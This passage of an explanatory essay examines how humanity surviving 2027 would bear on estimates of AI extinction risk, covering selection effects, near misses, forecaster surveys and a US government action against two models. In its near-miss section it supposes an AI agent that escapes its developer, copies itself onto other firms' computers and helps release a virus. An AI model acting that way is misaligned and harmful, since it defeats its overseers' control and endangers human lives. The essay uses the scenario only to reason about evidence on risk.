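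That confidence would fall to 10% only after 21 such periods in a row. Survival to the end of 2027 would be very weak evidence for Grilo's estimate of one in ten million over an estimate of one in 1,000, because it would multiply the odds in favour of the higher estimate by 0.999. It would be stronger evidence against very high estimates. In 2024, Grilo read Colbourn's numbers as giving an even chance of doom by the end of 2027, and survival would halve the odds in favour of that view.

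Human survival through 2027 also wouldn't show which argument was right. If advanced AI hasn't arrived by January 2028, the claim that it would leave people alive will still be untested. If it arrives in October 2027, three months of survival will be weak evidence for that claim, since nearly everyone who expects advanced AI to cause extinction expects that to take longer.

### The disasters nobody could record

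Anyone looking back in 2028 will find that humanity survived 2027, however dangerous the year was, so a record without extinction is partly a selection effect.

Philosophers disagree about how much to allow for the fact that nobody would be alive to observe human extinction. Some argue that our survival is therefore no evidence about the risk. Others usually reply with the example of a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds himself alive after every marksman has missed. He couldn't have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

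How much survival counts as evidence hardly matters for the 10% view. If it counts in full, it multiplies the odds that the view is right by 0.9, and if it doesn't count at all, it leaves them unchanged. Someone who started out 50% confident in the view would end up between 47% and 50%. The choice matters more for the view that extinction has a 50% chance, where the same person would end up between 33% and 50%. In both cases, correcting for selection makes survival weaker evidence of safety but gives no new reason to think that AI is dangerous.

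Records of smaller disasters are much more reliable, because most people live through them. If AI disasters happen independently and each has a 10% chance of killing everyone, survivors' records would contain, on average, 10% fewer disasters than if none could kill everyone. The records would be seriously misleading only if a large share of such disasters killed everyone.

### How a near miss would count

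Near misses can provide evidence that survival alone can't. Suppose that in 2027 an AI agent escapes its developer, copies itself to other companies' computers and helps release a dangerous virus before people stop it. The risk of extinction depends on how often such attempts happen and how likely each is to kill everyone. This one would show that they happen, but also that they can fail.

A single failed attempt could reasonably alarm a sceptic and reassure a pessimist. A sceptic who expected one attempt every thousand years would have to raise that rate a lot. A pessimist who already expected several a year would learn little about how often attempts happen, but would lower her estimate of how often they succeed. If she had thought every success rate between 0% and 100% equally likely, one failure would lower her average estimate from a half to a third.

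Participants in the 2023 study predicted how two disasters, the second worse than the first, would change their estimates. The first had to kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage within three days, and the second had to follow within three years and be at least ten times as bad. The median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%, while the median worried participant's would fall from 25% to 17%. But when the worried group had spent only about ten minutes on the question, their median prediction was a rise to 37%. After an hour's thought, one member said 6% and another 90%. People evidently don't know how they would react to a near miss, so neither side should put much trust in its predictions.

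The kind of accident also affects how much an estimate should change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey on major AI risks, forecasters most often expected a smaller AI disaster to come from a cyberattack or errors in critical infrastructure. A long power cut caused by a faulty AI would show that a company or government had given it too much control, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether an AI could find people on remote islands.

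People could learn from a near miss only if they found out why it stopped short. If a safeguard worked as intended, that would strongly support the survival argument. If the attack failed because of a programming mistake that the next model wouldn't make, that would strongly support the critic. If the attack succeeded completely but still left most of the world untouched, that would support the claim that killing everyone is hard.

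Governments' responses to early disasters would also be evidence, because many sceptics expect such disasters to make people act. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count as restricting a first release, because Anthropic had already released both models. It does show that a government can act quickly against a particular model, but officials could stop a dangerous unreleased AI only if they knew about it.
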